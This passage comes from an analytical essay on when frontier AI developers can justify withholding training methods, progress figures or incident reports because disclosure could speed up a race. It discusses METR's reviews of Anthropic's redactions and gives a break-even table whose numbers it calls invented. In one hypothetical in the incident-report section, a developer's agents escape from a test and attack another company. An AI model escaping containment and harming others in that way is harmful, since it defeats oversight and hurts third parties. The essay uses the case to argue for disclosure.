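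In the race argument, the equivalent of marginal risk is the number of months a rival gains from a disclosure, given what it would have learned anyway. One objection is that small gains add up. If fifty disclosures each save a rival a week, without overlap, together they save it nearly a year, even though the developer could truthfully call each one negligible. A developer worried about this should estimate the combined effect of a whole class of disclosures, such as everything it publishes about training efficiency in a year.

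Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in 2025 that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while the harm continued. Evidence about AI is also skewed because the companies that produce much of it choose what to reveal. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to start by making developers document their work and share more information, to produce better evidence.

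A developer that withholds information could fairly cite Casper and colleagues' warning to argue that the shortage of data on AI races does not prove races harmless. But it would be odd to use the warning to justify keeping progress data from everyone outside the company, because Casper and colleagues want outsiders to have more of the evidence they need to assess AI risks.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests a way to act before good evidence is available. He thought rigorous methods for managing AI risk might take decades to develop, and that companies should meanwhile adopt rough commitments and keep revising them. He argued that critics might do better to check how often companies revise these commitments, and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions, than to attack the lack of rigour. Karnofsky later joined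 Anthropic, but his approach would also place demands on the company. A developer could withhold a training method based on a rough estimate of how disclosure would affect a race, if it records the estimate, states what would change its mind and sets a date to review the decision.

### When one party can decide for everyone

The unilateralist's curse supports withholding in some situations. Suppose five developers have each discovered the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 20 percent chance of misjudging this and publishing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Real developers read the same literature and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the problem, suggested that someone in this position should give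 weight to what the others would decide. A developer that alone wants to publish should suspect that it has misjudged.

The unilateralist's curse matters much less when only one party has the information. No other company can use Anthropic's records to publish the causes of its acceleration, so the decision doesn't fall to the most optimistic member of a group. Anthropic may still misjudge the effect of publishing, but it is no more likely to do so than anyone else deciding alone.

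The same reasoning can also count against withholding when several parties each have a veto. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which each company could remove non-public information about itself. If a useful comparison needs data from all four, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the comparison has a 59 percent chance of being blocked, again assuming independent errors. Here, the company that objects should ask whether it is the one that has misjudged. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, so the public may have missed some useful ones even without a veto.

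### Narrower steps and how they fail

A developer that can't safely publish everything has several options short of silence. The most obvious is delay, which can work surprisingly well for methods. The hypothetical rival, for example, would need nine months to rediscover a method and five to copy it. If the developer publishes after four months, the rival finishes copying at month nine, when it would have finished alone, so permanent secrecy would achieve nothing more against that rival. If the rival's earlier work helps it copy faster, permanent secrecy would delay it a little longer. Permanent secrecy would also hold back weaker rivals for longer.

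Warnings become much less useful when they are delayed. Delay can also become a habit, as it may have with OpenAI's silence about the size of GPT-4. A developer that wants credit for a delay should announce a date on which it will either publish the information or explain why it still can't.

Another option is to publish totals or averages without the details behind them, but readers can infer a lot from a single figure. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output. He had to assume that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagreed with his modelling and his conclusion. A competitor could make the same calculation and might speed up because of a wrong figure.

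An average can also leave out important information. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may be due to changes in which tasks its researchers delegated. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. That breakdown is much more informative than the average, but it also gives a rival some idea of which work to give agents first.

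A developer can instead publish its conclusions and withhold the methods and data behind them. In the summary of its November assessment, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR calls the alternative "transparency about evidence", meaning that members of the public can assess the evidence themselves, compare it with other sources and reach their own conclusions. METR admitted that its assessment of Anthropic did not achieve this, and that people would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal on such important questions.

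Relying on conclusions is dangerous because they may be poorly supported. METR thought this was true of Anthropic's February case for low risk from automated research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that report. But the report only summarised some important evidence and left out the rest. A count of redactions would not have shown this omission, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate.

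Confidential access lets a reviewer check the evidence without informing rivals, but the value of the check depends on how independent the reviewer is. In its joint assessment with four companies, METR allowed any of them to drop out silently before approving the use of its information. METR objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal, partly because it needs to stay on good terms with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and was not very relevant to its main findings. To its credit, METR disclosed all this, but few readers of a favourable verdict would otherwise have guessed it.

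There are also too few people to do this work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization has struggled to hire enough researchers. If every developer relied on confidential review, the same small group might have to judge all of them.

Every additional reader could leak the information. METR (2026) sorts what it receives into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. Governments would need similar precautions, especially if they share information with each other. Thurnherr would let the British and American AI safety institutes freely share testing standards with their foreign counterparts. By default, they would not share test results for unreleased models, partly because of the risk of leaks.

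Finally, an independent person could rule on each redaction. METR has already published criteria for doing this. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it considered:

- the general nature and scope of the redactions
- whether it agreed with the reasons the company had given for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
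- whether the missing material was relevant to any substantial disagreement METR had with the report

METR applied these criteria to five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although the text was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had made the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm to itself.

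This is the most useful of the narrower steps because it forces someone to look at each passage. But Anthropic did not have to follow METR's advice. METR also publishes a general statement on whether redactions affected its conclusions. In the joint assessment, companies removed some details that METR found interesting, but METR did not consider the removals important enough to mention each one.

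US courts offer a stronger model. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington required agencies that withhold documents under the Freedom of Information Act to list what they withhold and justify each item. A judge can also read the documents in private and order their release. No one has that power over an AI developer's voluntary report. An arrangement that Anthropic and METR announced in October provides a weaker check. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they contain. But questioning a redaction may not get it removed, and Anthropic chose METR as the evaluator.

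### A break-even calculation

To compare the months gained with the public's loss, the developer needs to express both in the same unit, such as the chance of a disaster. Withholding is worthwhile on these terms if:

months gained × reduction in risk per month > reduction in risk from outside scrutiny

Dividing the right-hand side by the reduction in risk per month gives the break-even point, the number of months that withholding must gain to be worthwhile.

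Suppose each month gained lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points if the leading developer spends it on safety, and has no effect otherwise. If there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will spend it on safety, each month gained lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points on average. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Information | Months gained by withholding | Benefit of those months | Loss of outside scrutiny | Break-even point | Net change in the chance of disaster |
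|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 4 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 1 month | −0.3 points |
| Progress figure | 1 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 3 months | +0.2 points |
| Incident report | 0.5 | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 5 months | +0.45 points |

With these numbers, the developer should withhold the method and publish the rest. But if there were only a 10 percent chance that the leader would spend the extra time on safety, a month would be worth 0.02 points, and withholding the method would have to gain five months, rather than one, to break even. It gains only four, so the developer should publish the method too. The developer's plans for the extra time can therefore matter as much as how useful the method is to rivals.

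If the race were so close that a month was worth 0.4 points, withholding the progress figure to gain one month would instead lower the risk by 0.1 points overall. Two people who agree on what rivals would learn from a disclosure can therefore still disagree about whether to publish it, because they have different views of how close the race is.

The calculation also shows why full secrecy isn't justified just because it lowers risk more than full publication does. Suppose the developer showed its method to an outside evaluator who could provide 80 percent of the benefit of public scrutiny. The loss of scrutiny would then add only 0.02 points of risk instead of 0.1. Even with a 5 percent chance that the evaluator immediately leaked the method and eliminated the gain from withholding it, sharing it only with the evaluator would lower the risk by 0.36 points, compared with 0.3 for complete secrecy.

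Nobody can estimate these numbers accurately for a real case, but writing down rough estimates still shows which assumption determines the conclusion. A critic can then argue about that assumption instead of the developer's motives.

### A training method, a progress figure and an incident report

A developer's case for withholding information is usually strongest when the information is a training method. Suppose a developer has found a way to train models with a third of the computing power. Rivals that already have the chips could copy the method, and the developer can estimate how long they would take with and without a published description. It would still have to explain how it will use its lead, and to let an evaluator examine any safety problems with the method. The case would no longer hold if a rival published something similar, because little would be left to protect. The Corson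 panel made a similar point about research that the Soviet Union could get elsewhere.

A developer needs evidence of what rivals already believe before it withholds a progress figure, such as how fast its research is accelerating. A record of how accurately its own staff have guessed competitors' progress would help. Without this evidence, the developer should publish the figure with its range of uncertainty and an explanation of what it measures.

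The case for withholding a figure is stronger when it reveals a capability no product has yet shown, because the figure also gives rivals a target. The developer might then round the score, or say that the score has crossed a threshold without saying exactly when.

The race argument will almost always fail as a reason to withhold an incident report. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and attack another company. Other developers need to know how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner. The developer may have good reason to leave out details of a security flaw until the victim has fixed it, but that is a concern about misuse, and it normally lasts for days or weeks. A report might also reveal how well the agents worked together, which could interest a rival, but the developer could describe how its safeguards failed without explaining how it trained the agents to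 cooperate.

### Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's figures

Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment meet part of the test. McCandlish gave a plausible way that disclosure could fuel a race: revealing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. METR could still state its main conclusions, and its table gave readers some idea of what was missing.

Anthropic did not say publicly which rivals it had in mind or how many months it expected to gain. It also did not explain how it would use that time, although McCandlish promised a report that would include new steps on safety and security. METR's table is much better than cutting text without marking it, but readers cannot tell which redactions protect Anthropic's business and which prevent harm.

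The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's other conduct is consistent with its stated concerns. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin listed conduct he thought hard to reconcile with them, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Withholding information does less good if Anthropic uses the months gained to race, but Amodei's examples are evidence that it sometimes puts other considerations ahead of revenue.

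The public version of METR's assessment also reveals quite a lot about Anthropic's position. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October. Rivals can use these dates to estimate how often Anthropic trains a new model. Anthropic was apparently willing to let competitors know this, which fits McCandlish's explanation that it wanted to protect information about what caused the acceleration. That willingness also weakens any claim that publishing a few more scores would be dangerous merely because they show where Anthropic stands.

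The burden of proof for withholding methods is light, so Anthropic's redactions of specific training improvements probably pass for now, subject to an estimate of the months gained and a review date. Anthropic hasn't justified removing the analysis of bottlenecks, which the public needs to judge how much faster progress might become. The change of wording in the August risk report fails the test because it concealed uncertainty about a threshold that triggers safety commitments, and a marked redaction was an obvious narrower option.

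OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores and needed no justification for doing so. If it had withheld them, it would have struggled to pass the test, as with most progress figures. OpenAI did withhold the details of how it had improved its models, and it can defend that on the same grounds as Anthropic's redactions of training methods.

OpenAI should still have estimated the effect on rivals before publishing, because it could not take the scores back. The riskiest part was probably its account of where new abilities had appeared and where it expected more. Other leading developers may have noticed similar patterns in their own models, so the unilateralist's curse applies to this kind of information. Asking a few of them in confidence would have been an easy precaution, though a company in the lead might not trust the answers, and its lawyers would want to keep the question narrow.

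Anthropic could meet much more of the test without revealing any redacted passage. It could sort the passages into methods, progress figures and findings of risk, and give a range of months for each group. It could let METR say publicly which redactions it considers unjustified, as METR can under the October arrangement. It could also set a date for releasing whatever rivals have found out for themselves by then.
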